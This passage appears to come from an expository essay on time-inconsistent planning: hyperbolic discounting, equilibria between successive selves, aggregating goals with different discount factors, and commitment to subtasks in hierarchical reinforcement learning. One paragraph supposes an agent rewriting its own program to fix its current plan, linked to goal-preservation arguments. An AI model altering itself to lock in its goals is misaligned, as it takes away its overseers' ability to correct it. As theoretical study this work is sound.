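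In a second example from Skalse and Abate, a reversal makes a completed subgoal useless. With the same weights, an agent can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), or it can go home at any point before exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. The naive agent pays for the membership and never uses it. The sophisticated agent doesn't buy one, and the resolute agent buys one and exercises.

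An observer can mistake a reversal for evidence of a different goal. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people an agent that chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% of them still inferred that it preferred the café. Their computer model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. But even better inference can't always identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that many different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour in a hyperbolic agent, and that these same functions can produce different behaviour in an exponential agent.

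### Planning as a game between successive selves

We can describe Beth's plan as the outcome of a game with one player for each time step. Each player, or "self", chooses only the action at its own step and judges the result by its own discount function. A plan is a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if no self, at any point the agent might reach, can do better by changing its action while the others keep to the plan. If the task has a last step, the agent can find such a plan by working backwards from that step, as Beth did.

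Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan exists even for tasks that never end, if each step has finitely many options and rewards in the distant future eventually stop mattering. There may be more than one. The agent with the two-step window has two equilibria in the growing-prize game: take the prize at any odd step, or take it at any even step. In the first, the agent takes 1/2 at once because its next self will wait and the prize after that is outside its window. In the second, it waits one step and gets 2/3. Either is better than waiting forever, but the agent's selves have to expect the same one. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

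An equilibrium plan also has drawbacks. Beth reaches the café two steps later than the resolute agent, and the sophisticated gym-goer misses benefits that its first self thought worth the effort. Predicting a bias doesn't remove it either. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that multiply the value of whatever happens at the current step by a factor b and count all later steps equally. Suppose b is 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday or 1.5 on Friday. On Thursday, the agent counts the effort as 2 units if it writes the report that day and 1.5 if it waits, so it puts the report off even if it is fully aware of its bias.

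Kleinberg and colleagues represent a task as a graph in which points are stages of progress and links are possible actions, each requiring some effort. They prove that a sophisticated agent never spends more than b times the effort of the easiest route to the goal. A naive agent's total effort can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, because it may keep putting off a job that gets harder every day. An agent that knows it is biased but underestimates b can do just as badly.

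When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. Suppose b is 2, so an immediate prize counts double, and the agent may take one of eleven prizes, offered one per step. The first is worth 1, and each later prize is worth 1.9 times the one before, so the last is worth about 613. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the second-to-last prize if it got that far, since twice that prize is more than the last one. Given that, it would take the prize before that, and so on back to the start, so it takes the first prize. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for the last prize, but takes the second-to-last, worth about 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one can lose almost all of it.

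### When fewer choices help

Removing an option can help a time-inconsistent agent, though it can never help a consistent one, which could simply have ignored the option. In the prize game, if somebody removes the option of taking the second-to-last prize, the agent at that step has to go on to the last prize, worth 613. A sophisticated agent can count on this at every earlier step, so it waits, and its reward rises from 1 to 613. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that deleting a small fraction of the links in a graph is enough to reduce the worst possible loss from exponential to polynomial in the size of the task.

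The same can happen with naive agents. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives the example of a student who has three weeks to finish two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, but she discounts all future effort and rewards by half.

In week 1, she plans to do nothing that week and one project in each of the remaining two weeks. She weighs the effort as 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5, well below the 8 at which she now values passing. In week 2, she weighs the effort of keeping to this plan as 4 + 4/2 = 6 and that of leaving both projects to the last week as 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3, the effort of doing both projects is 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, she can't leave both to the last week, so she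 does one in each of the last two weeks and passes.

Deleting options can also stop a naive agent from reaching its goal. Kleinberg and Oren describe a graph in which a naive agent reaches the goal only because it starts on a route it never finishes. They compare this to somebody who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist, finds the training too demanding, and happily carries on as an amateur. Without the unrealistic option, this person would never have started. A sophisticated agent that would finish a task will still finish it if every route except the one it takes is deleted.

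Adding an option can help a sophisticated agent too. Suppose the report due on Friday could also wait until Saturday, when it would take 2.25 units of effort. On Friday the agent would put it off again, because 2.25 is less than the 3 units needed that day. The sophisticated agent foresees this on Thursday, so it compares 2 units that day with 2.25 on Saturday and writes the report at once. The naive agent ends up working on Saturday. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can reveal which kind of person one is observing. It can make only a naive person finish later and only a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if neither uses it.

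A larger reward can stop an agent from starting a task, for a similar reason. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, again with b = 2, the first step costs 3. The agent can then finish at once at a cost of 3, or move on at no cost and finish later at a cost of 5. With a reward of 9, the agent would give up at the later step, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 by then. It therefore expects to finish at once, so the task seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9 from the start, and the agent begins. With a reward of 10, it would be willing to complete the later step, so it expects to postpone. The task now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11 from the start, and the agent doesn't begin. With a reward of 11, it does.

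### Binding or changing a later self

A sophisticated agent has a reason to limit what it can do later. At the start, Beth values the café at 3 by the long route and would value it at 3.86 by the short route if she could be sure of walking past the shop, so she would give up as much as 0.86 to have somebody lock the shop's door. Alice would give up nothing, because she doesn't expect to go in. Lattimore and Hutter similarly point out that an agent that knows it will soon be short-sighted for a while may gain by giving something up to commit itself now.

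Beth's later self has the opposite interest. At the door, she would give up as much as 1 unit of value to have it unlocked, since the doughnut is then worth 10 and the café 9. Her earlier self gains nothing from an arrangement that her later self can easily undo, so it has a reason to make the arrangement hard to reverse. The two selves share a single goal but have conflicting subgoals, and each is right by its own weights. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences shift over time, there is no longer one clear sense in which one policy is better than another.

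An agent that could rewrite its own program could also change how it counts time. If Beth made her later selves count from the start of her walk instead of from the present step, their weights would stay proportional to her first ones and they would carry out her first plan. Judged from the start of the walk, this change works as well as a locked door and has no downside. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to protect their goals from change. Here the agent would protect its current ranking of plans by altering how it weighs time. Which plan it fixed would depend on when it first got the chance. At any of the first four steps it would commit to the café, but at the door it would commit to the doughnut. An agent with consistent discounting has no such reason to alter itself.

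Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that binding an agent to its initial plan can turn out badly when events differ from what it expected, especially over a long period. They prefer the equilibrium plan for an agent that acts on somebody's behalf and keeps learning, because the agent can re-examine that plan at any time and still want to follow it. The objection to binding is weaker for events the agent can foresee, because a resolute policy can include instructions for them, such as taking the long route if the short one is blocked. It is stronger when the agent's picture of the world was wrong, because a commitment that keeps the agent from giving in to temptation may also keep it from changing course for a good reason.

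## Combining goals that have different discount factors

A fixed discount factor stops an agent with one goal from reversing its plans, but an agent that adds up two such goals can still reverse its plans if their discount factors differ.

In Pitis's example of the problem, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Each step of play earns 0.5 towards a play goal with γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of 2 steps. Each step of work earns 0.3 towards a work goal with γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of 10 steps. The agent scores each plan by adding the plan's values for the two goals.

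| Plan | Play goal | Work goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, so the agent plays. At the next step it faces the same choice. If it scores its plans again with both goals counting equally, it gets the same table and plays again. It always intends to start work at the next step but never does, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

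Each goal is consistent by itself. The play goal always favours playing, and the work goal always favours working. The reversal comes from adding them, because the play goal's rewards shrink faster with delay. Seen from step 0, the two activities have the following values at each step.

| Step | Playing | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.219 |

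Playing is worth more at step 0, and working is worth more from step 1 onwards. But when step 1 arrives, the agent treats it as a new step 0, so playing is again worth more (0.5 versus 0.3).

This agent is naive, since it expects to keep to its plan. A sophisticated agent may do no better. If the task has a last step, the agent will play at that step. Nothing it does at the step before can change this, so it plays there too, and so on back to the start. If the task never ends, there is also a better equilibrium, in which the agent plays once and then works, but would play forever if it broke this plan. Breaking the plan would then reduce its value from 3.00 to 1.00, so the agent keeps to it. This requires the agent to remember whether it has broken the plan.

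### When the best plan switches

Suppose the short-term goal earns a per step with discount factor γ_short, and the long-term goal earns b per step with γ_long. As long as today's choice doesn't affect later options, the best plan pursues the short-term goal while a × γ_short^t is greater than b × γ_long^t, which means until

t = ln(a/b) / ln(γ_long/γ_short).

For work and play, this is ln(0.5/0.3)/ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.87, so the agent should switch at step 1. If playing earned 5 instead of 0.5, the formula would give 4.8, and the agent should play for five steps before switching to work.

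If a is no greater than b, the agent should pursue the long-term goal from the start, and it never reverses. An agent that earned 0.6 for working would work at every step, even if it replanned each time. The robot with one parcel doesn't reverse either. If it adds its delivery score at γ = 0.9 to its battery score at γ = 0.99, charging first is worth 100.73 and delivering first is worth 2.80. Different discount factors make reversals possible, but a reversal also requires a short-term reward that outweighs the long-term reward when it is immediate and not when it is delayed.

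Bringing the discount factors closer together postpones the switch. If the play goal had γ = 0.89, the best plan would be to play for 46 steps before starting work. If both goals had γ = 0.9, the agent would never switch, because playing earns more than working and both rewards would shrink at the same rate. Always playing would be worth 5, compared with 3 for always working.

Equal horizons therefore stop this agent from reversing its plans, but it still never works. It now plans to play forever, whereas before it kept intending to stop. The goals also still favour opposite first steps. If the original discount factors expressed what somebody wanted, matching them removes the inconsistency by giving up on that person's long-term goal.

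### Policies that depend on the step number

A stationary policy can't carry out the plan of playing once and then working, because the agent's situation is the same at every step. Such a policy could play with probability p at each step, which is worth p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 3.00, or 3 − 2p. The best choice is therefore p = 0, which means always working. This is worth 3.00, or 0.2 less than the best plan.

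Feinberg and Shwartz studied sums of this kind long before Pitis. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), they proved that in some problems with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy falls short of the best possible value by at least some fixed amount, even if policies can choose actions randomly. They also proved that every finite problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the step number, and that becomes stationary after some step.

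The policy eventually stops changing because the goal with the largest discount factor comes to dominate. In the example, the weight on the work goal relative to the play goal grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step, so by step 10 it is about 357 times as large as at the start. In a finite problem, any action that isn't optimal for the dominant goal reduces the value achieved on that goal by at least some minimum amount. Once gains on the other goals carry too little weight to make up for this loss, the agent should choose only among actions that are best for the dominant goal, and use the other goals to break ties.

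Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* describes several practical problems that involve more than one discount factor. In manufacturing, for example, different costs may fall at different rates as workers gain experience and components become cheaper. Feinberg and Shwartz make the step number part of the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. An agent choosing between work and play can use γ = 0.9 for both if the reward for playing shrinks at each step, from 0.5 to 0.278 and then 0.154. The reward for working stays at 0.3, so the agent plays once and then works.

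They also warn that there may be no optimal policy if one goal is discounted and the other is a long-run average. Suppose the work goal counted only the average reward per step. Playing for n steps and then working forever would score 1 − 0.5^n for play and 0.3 for work. Each extra step of play would raise the total towards 1.3, so no finite n is best, but an agent that never stopped playing would score only 1.

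### Why a single reward can't do the job

Adding up values might simply be a bad way to combine goals. Pitis therefore starts from the conditions that any reasonable method should meet:

- Each goal, and the combination, ranks plans and gambles between plans as standard decision theory requires. The rankings contain no cycles, for example, and mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
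- The agent ranks tomorrow's plans today in the same way as it will rank them tomorrow.
- If two plans are equally good for every goal, they are equally good for the combination.
- The method works for any set of goals that meet the first two conditions, and each goal has some influence.

He also assumes at first that the ranking of future plans depends only on the present state, not on what happened before. He proves that no method can meet all these requirements.

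The proof uses two earlier results. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under the first and third conditions, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking). The second result is that, under the first two conditions, every value must equal a reward now plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. The combination must therefore have its own discount factor, γ_c.

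Suppose the agent is about to take some action and will then follow either plan A or plan B. For two goals with weights w₁ and w₂, let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which A is better than B, measured at the next step. There are two ways to calculate how much better A is for the combination, measured now. Discounting each goal's difference first and then adding them gives

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

Adding the differences first and then discounting the sum gives

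γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. If A and B are equally good for the second goal, D₂ is zero, so γ₁ must equal γ_c. If they are equally good for the first goal, γ₂ must equal γ_c. The two goals must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the method work for any goals.

In the work-and-play example, we can find such pairs by comparing the plan "play once, then always work" with gambles between always playing and always working. The plan has a value of 0.5 under the play goal and 2.7 under the work goal.

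An even gamble between always playing and always working is worth 0.5 for the play goal and 1.5 for the work goal. The plan is equally good for the play goal and better by 1.2 for the work goal. One step earlier, that advantage is 1.08, so the combined discount factor has to be 0.9. A gamble with a 10% chance of always playing and a 90% chance of always working is worth 0.1 for the play goal and 2.7 for the work goal. The plan is equally good for the work goal and better by 0.4 for the play goal. One step earlier, that advantage is only 0.2, so the combined discount factor has to be 0.5.

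The theorem still holds if each goal's discount factor varies with the state and action, but not if the factors are always equal.

One can avoid the result by rejecting one of its conditions, and Pitis acknowledges that some researchers dispute the ones about gambles and about consistency over time. He also says there may be a correct, "objective" discount factor that every goal should use. Using it would remove the obstacle, but only by overriding people's actual time preferences.

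### Letting the weights change

Pitis solves the problem by dropping the assumption that history doesn't matter. After every step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. The new weights, w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, are those in the first expression above, so the agent ranks the remaining plans as it did one step earlier.

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one step, the play goal has a weight of 0.5 and the work goal 0.9.

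| Plan from step 1 | With fresh weights | With updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Play once more, then always work | 3.20 | 2.68 |

The agent would play again with fresh weights, but with updated weights it works. It keeps working because the ratio of the weights moves further towards the work goal at every step. Its total, judged from the start, is 0.5 + 2.70 = 3.20.

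An agent could also avoid reversals by storing its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Ten choices between work and play produce 1,024 possible histories. With Pitis's method, the agent stores only one extra number per goal and updates it as it goes along.

He describes these numbers as a way to keep track of past play, so that the agent doesn't get rewarded for playing repeatedly. But with constant discount factors, only the number of elapsed steps matters. If the agent had worked at step 0, it should still work at step 1, because the weights would still be 0.5 and 0.9. A clock would be enough, as in Feinberg and Shwartz's approach. The extra numbers are more useful when discount factors depend on states and actions, because two histories of the same length can then lead to different weights.

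### What the solution leaves open

The theorem fixes the ratio of the weights but not their overall size, so it doesn't determine the combined discount factor. Using the highest individual factor, 0.9, would give weights of 0.56 and 1 after one step. Scaling the weights so that they always add up to 1 would give 0.36 and 0.64. The agent's choices from a given starting point are the same either way, but the difference matters when comparing how well the agent is doing after two different histories. Pitis regards the choice of scale as a normative question and warns against settling it with whichever answer seems to work.

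The starting weights and the starting date affect behaviour more directly. If the work goal began with a weight of 2, the agent would work from the first step. If the play goal began with a weight of 3, it would play for three steps. And if somebody restarted the agent every morning with both weights at 1, it would play every day.

It isn't obvious why one starting date should determine all later choices. Judged from the first step, playing once before working is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working, and it is no worse when judged from later steps. But the same argument could be made at each later step for playing once more.

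The updated weights can also become extreme. Suppose an unexpected opportunity at step 10 would earn 100 for the play goal. After ten updates, that opportunity counts for about 0.098, while an ordinary step of work, which earns 0.3, counts for about 0.105, so the agent would turn down the opportunity and work. This is consistent with its original preferences, but it would be strange in a household robot if the play goal belonged to one of its owners. Pitis accepts that current decision-makers shouldn't always have to carry out their predecessors' preferences, and he suggests compromises in which the early preferences expire or fade.

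### Averaging patient and impatient goals

Work and play earn different rewards. Reversals can also occur when two goals value exactly the same thing and differ only in patience.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine (γ = 0.5) and Patience (γ = 0.8), who make decisions by adding up their values. They can each have 10 at one step or 15 at the next. Constantine prefers the 10 however far away the choice is, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to him when the 10 is available. Patience always prefers the 15, which is worth 12 to her at that point.

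Together they take the 10 if it is available immediately, because its total value is 20 and the 15's is 19.5. If both rewards are one step further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The delay halves Constantine's stake in the decision, from 2.5 to 1.25, but reduces Patience's only from 2 to 1.6.

The same effect appears in any average of discount functions with different discount factors. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.9 and both functions count equally, a reward t steps away has a weight of (0.5^t + 0.9^t)/2.

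| Steps away | Average weight | Ratio to the previous weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.84 |

Each ratio acts as the discount factor for one more step of delay. The first is the simple average of 0.5 and 0.9, and later ones rise towards 0.9 because the goal with the 0.5 discount factor contributes less and less to the total. The combined agent therefore discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future, although neither goal does so by itself.

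With a continuous range of discount factors, the average can be exactly hyperbolic. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is the integral of γ^t over that range, which is 1/(1+t). More generally, if each factor is γ = e^(−r) and the discount rates r follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight is 1/(1+kt).

The two people looking for a café, who discounted by 1/(1+t), could therefore each be pursuing the sum of many goals with fixed discount factors. The agents that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, which count the current step double and all later steps equally, behave as if they gave equal weight to a goal with γ = 0 and a goal with γ = 1. According to *Decreasing impatience* (2021), aggregating exponential discount functions can produce any discount function under which impatience declines with delay. An observer can't tell from such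 a pattern alone whether the agent has one goal with declining impatience or several goals with fixed discount factors.

### Uncertainty about how long a task will last

Such averages also arise when an agent is uncertain about its lifetime. Jackson and Yariv mention a 1998 paper in which Sozou showed that uncertainty about a constant risk can produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose an agent has only one goal and no impatience, but doesn't know whether its chance of surviving each step is 0.5 or 0.9. If it considers the two equally likely, its chance of surviving t steps is the average in the table above.

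This agent shouldn't reverse its plans, because surviving gives it information. After one step, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of survival under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability that the agent is in the safer environment rises from 50% to 64%, and its estimated chance of surviving the next step becomes 0.76, matching the table. This is the same calculation as Pitis's update with weights that add up to 1. An agent that ignored the evidence of its own survival would go back to 50% at each step and could reverse its plans as the couple do.

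Both agents do the same calculation, but for different reasons. The uncertain agent updates its weights because it has learned something about the world. The agent that combines work and play has learned nothing, and updates its weights only to stay consistent with its first plan.

### Does every compromise lead to reversals?

Jackson and Yariv asked whether groups could avoid the problem by combining preferences another way, such as maximising the value of the worst-off member. They considered any method that scores each sequence of outcomes and meets a weak efficiency condition, which requires the group to prefer one sequence to another if every member does. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of their paper, they state that if members differ in their time preferences, every such method is either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning it follows one member's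 preferences and ignores the rest.

The proof in the 2011 version begins with a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed that preferences consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense must use a single discount factor. If the group's factor is higher than every member's, the group will accept some delays that all its members would reject, and if it is lower than every member's, the group will reject some delays that they would all accept.

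A compromise discount factor, set between the members' own, can go against what every member prefers. Suppose one member has γ = 0, another has γ = 1, and the group uses γ = 0.5. The table shows how three sequences of rewards score at each discount factor.

| Discount factor | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 4, 16 | 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

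Both members prefer the second sequence to the first, the impatient one because it gives more immediately and the patient one because it gives more in total. But the group prefers the first, because the compromise gives a lot of weight to the loss at the middle step. To satisfy the efficiency condition, the group's discount factor has to match some member's exactly, and Jackson and Yariv show that the group's score must then give no weight to any member with a different factor.

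Designers who try to remove conflicts by giving all of an agent's goals a compromise discount factor can make the agent reject a change that is better for every goal. Suppose two goals value the same rewards, one at γ = 0.5 and the other at γ = 0.9, and the designer chooses 0.7 as a natural compromise. A change that adds 4.7 to the reward at the current step, subtracts 14 at the next and adds 10 at the one after is worth +0.2 at both original discount factors. At γ = 0.7 it is worth −0.2, so the agent would reject it.

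Majority voting doesn't require a common discount factor, but it can produce cycles. Suppose a third member has γ = 0.5. Then two of the three members prefer the second sequence in the table to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third. Whichever sequence the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. Jackson and Yariv prove that all non-dictatorial voting methods produce such cycles unless the available sequences are tightly restricted.

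### Time consistency without time invariance

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion that groups must be time-inconsistent. In their view, Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties.

One is time invariance, and the other is what economists call *stationarity*, which is unrelated to stationary policies. Preferences are stationary if adding the same first step to the start of two plans never changes which one is better. Constantine and Patience violate this condition because they prefer 10 now to 15 one step later, but prefer the 15 when both are delayed by one more step.

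The couple can violate stationarity without later changing their minds, because they express both preferences on the same day, about different pairs of rewards. What they do the next day depends on the weights they use then. With equal weights, the total is 20 for taking the 10 and 19.5 for waiting, so they abandon their plan and take the 10. If they first multiply their weights by 0.5 and 0.8, the totals are 13 and 13.35, as they were the day before, and they wait.

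Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their group must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal show that a weighted sum of values is time-consistent exactly when each person's weight is proportional to their original weight times their discount factor raised to the power of the time elapsed. Pitis published the same rule for artificial agents five years later. The sum is time-invariant exactly when the weights stay constant.

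The disagreement is therefore about which property to give up. Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner divides the money equally between them and leaves. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. A time-consistent planner would let each twin keep what she has left. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide the remaining money equally again, taking some from Bertha and giving it to Ada.

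Millner and Heal believe most people would find the second division unfair. They suggest that Ada's weight might shrink for a reason unrelated to punishing her. If the planner gives fixed weights to each twin's wellbeing over the whole period since the inheritance, discounted from that date, Ada's later years count for less because she gave them less weight at the start.

Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when the people making the decisions change over time. In another of their examples, a country discovers oil and every generation decides how much to extract. Each generation has some members who care a lot about the future and some who don't. Each is likely to weigh its own members' opinions, without reducing anyone's influence because of what impatient citizens wanted a century earlier. Millner and Heal offer this as a description of how such decisions are made, and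 don't claim that it is the right way to make them.

Whether an artificial agent should change the weights on its goals over time may likewise depend on whose goals they are. If two people give a robot a single task that lasts an hour, there is a good case for changing the weights, because both can see what they got from the original plan. If the robot works in a house for twenty years, changing the weights could eventually lead it to ignore an impatient owner's new requests altogether. Constant weights would preserve that owner's influence, but the robot might then keep postponing the same job.

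### People who choose on behalf of a group

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people handle this problem when they decide for others. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports that three quarters of these "social planners" were present-biased, meaning they favoured the earlier reward when it was immediate but the later one when both were further away. Fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the researchers' definition. About a third chose as if they were adding up the payoffs, while the others also cared to varying degrees about how evenly the payoffs were distributed.

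In the study described in the 2011 paper, 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three. The researchers gave the group members artificial discount factors by reducing the cash value of rewards that stood for later periods, rather than making anyone wait.

In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same payment whatever the planner chose. The early option paid the first two members 105 cents each, and the late option paid them 32 and 144. When both options were one period further away, the early one paid 21 and 95, and the late one paid 6 and 130. The early option therefore had the higher total in the first case, 210 to 176, and the late option had the higher total in the second, 136 to 116. More than a third of the planners chose the option with the higher total both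 times.

The planners' own impatience can't explain the result, because the experiment involved no real delays. The result supports the idea that people who try to be fair to both patient and impatient members of a group will treat near and distant choices differently. But as Millner and Heal point out, the planners made each choice only once. To test whether they were time-consistent, the researchers would have had to let them choose a plan and carry out its first step, then ask them to choose again. The experiment tested stationarity, and a planner who fails that test may still carry out every plan.

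Data on household spending fit the same interpretation. Adams and colleagues (2014) found that a model with one shared discount factor and constant weights poorly explained what households bought over time. A model in which the members had different discount factors did much better, and the researchers concluded that differences in patience made households time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal interpret the same evidence as time-consistent behavior, because each member's weight in the more successful model changes over time exactly as consistency requires.

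## Hierarchical agents: committing to subtasks and rewarding levels separately

The goals discussed so far came from outside the agent, but an agent can also create goals with different horizons by dividing a long task into shorter subtasks. Sutton, Singh and colleagues point out in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* that engineers often already have controllers for a robot's subtasks, and the hard part is choosing and switching among them.

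Dividing a task can create conflict in two ways. The agent may carry on with a subtask after another has become more valuable, or it may finish a subtask in a way that makes the rest of the task harder.

### Subtasks as options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include options. An option has three parts:

- a start set, which contains the states in which the agent may begin the option
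- a policy, which chooses the agent's actions while the option is running
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in a given state.

"Drive to the customer" could be an option that the robot may start anywhere on its map. The option's policy follows the shortest route, and its stopping rule gives a probability of 1 of ending at the customer's door and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

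Suppose an option lasts k steps and ends in state s′. Its value is the discounted reward that the agent collects on the way, plus the discounted value of the state where it ends:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s′).

With γ = 0.9, an option that gives a reward of −1 on each of three steps and ends in a state with a value of 20 has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20, or 11.87. If the duration is random, the agent averages over the possible durations.

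Because the discount depends on the number of steps, grouping actions into options changes the discount factor between decisions but not the value of a course of action or how far ahead the agent looks. If every option lasts 10 steps and γ is 0.99 per step, the discount factor from one decision to the next is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The agent's horizon is then about 10.5 decisions, or 105 steps, which is close to the 100-step horizon of a level that decides at every step with the same γ. Two levels can therefore have different discount factors and still look about equally far ahead.

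### Reconsidering before a subtask ends

An agent normally follows an option until its stopping rule ends it. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 sets out for a customer six steps away, where it will earn 10. Two steps later, it receives another order, worth 8 and only one step away, and it can serve only one customer. Carrying on is now worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56, while switching is worth 8 × 0.9, or 7.2. But the option doesn't end until the robot reaches the first customer, so a robot that commits to its options carries on and gets 0.64 less in discounted reward than if it had switched.

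Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent can safely drop this commitment. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. The resulting policy is at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better from any state from which the agent might reach a point where switching increases value.

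To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt an option only once and must then return to its original policy. It interrupts only when this raises the value of what follows, so it can't do worse than if it never interrupted. The same argument applies to each further interruption.

The argument assumes that the agent ranks plans the same way at every step. A hyperbolic agent like Beth doesn't, so a commitment could protect her first plan. An agent with a fixed γ doesn't need this protection, so committing to an option can only make it miss opportunities.

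### Two losses from commitment

Liu and Jing (2026) show in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that committing to a subtask can reduce an agent's return in two ways. It can stop the agent from reacting to events, and it can affect what the agent learns, because the best subtask for an agent that has to finish it may not be the best for an agent that can switch.

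In their example, an agent walks along a corridor around a rectangular block. It starts on the bottom side, one step from the lower right corner, and has to reach the upper left corner. Going left takes 12 steps and going right takes 14. Each lower corner has an instant shortcut that works half the time when the agent enters. The left shortcut moves the agent two squares up the left side, while the right one moves it all the way up the right side, five steps from the goal.

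The agent moves by choosing subtasks of the form "walk to this square", where the square is always five steps away. If it goes left, its first target is the square just above the lower left corner. When the shortcut works, the agent lands one square beyond this target. If it is committed to the subtask, it walks back down to the target before continuing up, so the journey takes 12 steps whether or not the shortcut works. If it can choose a new subtask, it keeps going up and needs 10 steps. The journey then takes 11 steps on average.

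If the agent goes right, its first target is halfway up the right side. A committed agent that jumps to the top walks four squares back down to the target and then climbs again, so it always needs 14 steps. An agent that can choose again turns left at the top and walks straight to the goal. If the shortcut fails, it steps out of the corner and back in to try again. These retries add an average of two steps, so the agent needs 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps on average.

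Every step costs 1, which gives the following returns.

| What the agent trained for | Commits to subtasks | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (goes left) | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again (goes right) | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained to commit to its subtasks is right to go left, because it can't benefit from the better shortcut. Letting this agent choose again saves one step, and retraining it to use that freedom saves another three. Retraining it this way but still making it commit is worse than leaving it unchanged.

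After a jump up the right side, the best next step is down for the subtask but left for the whole task. This conflict doesn't come from a difference in discount factors, since each level loses 1 per step and neither discounts.

### How much commitment costs in practice

Liu and Jing measured both losses in Four Rooms, a grid divided into rooms connected by doorways. They used Option-Critic, an algorithm that learns options from experience. To create unexpected events, they made some moves slip to a random neighbouring square. In other runs, they added jumps to a random square anywhere on the grid. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of the event was one third.

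| Setting | Committed | Same policy, chooses again | Trained to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jumps, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jumps, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Liu and Jing tested twelve combinations of event, probability and number of options. Choosing again at every step reduced the average number of steps in all twelve, by between 6% and 28%, and training for it reduced the average further each time. The largest reduction from training was from 41.8 to 16.5 steps, but a few poorly trained policies may account for much of that difference, because the ten policies behind the 41.8 average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.1.

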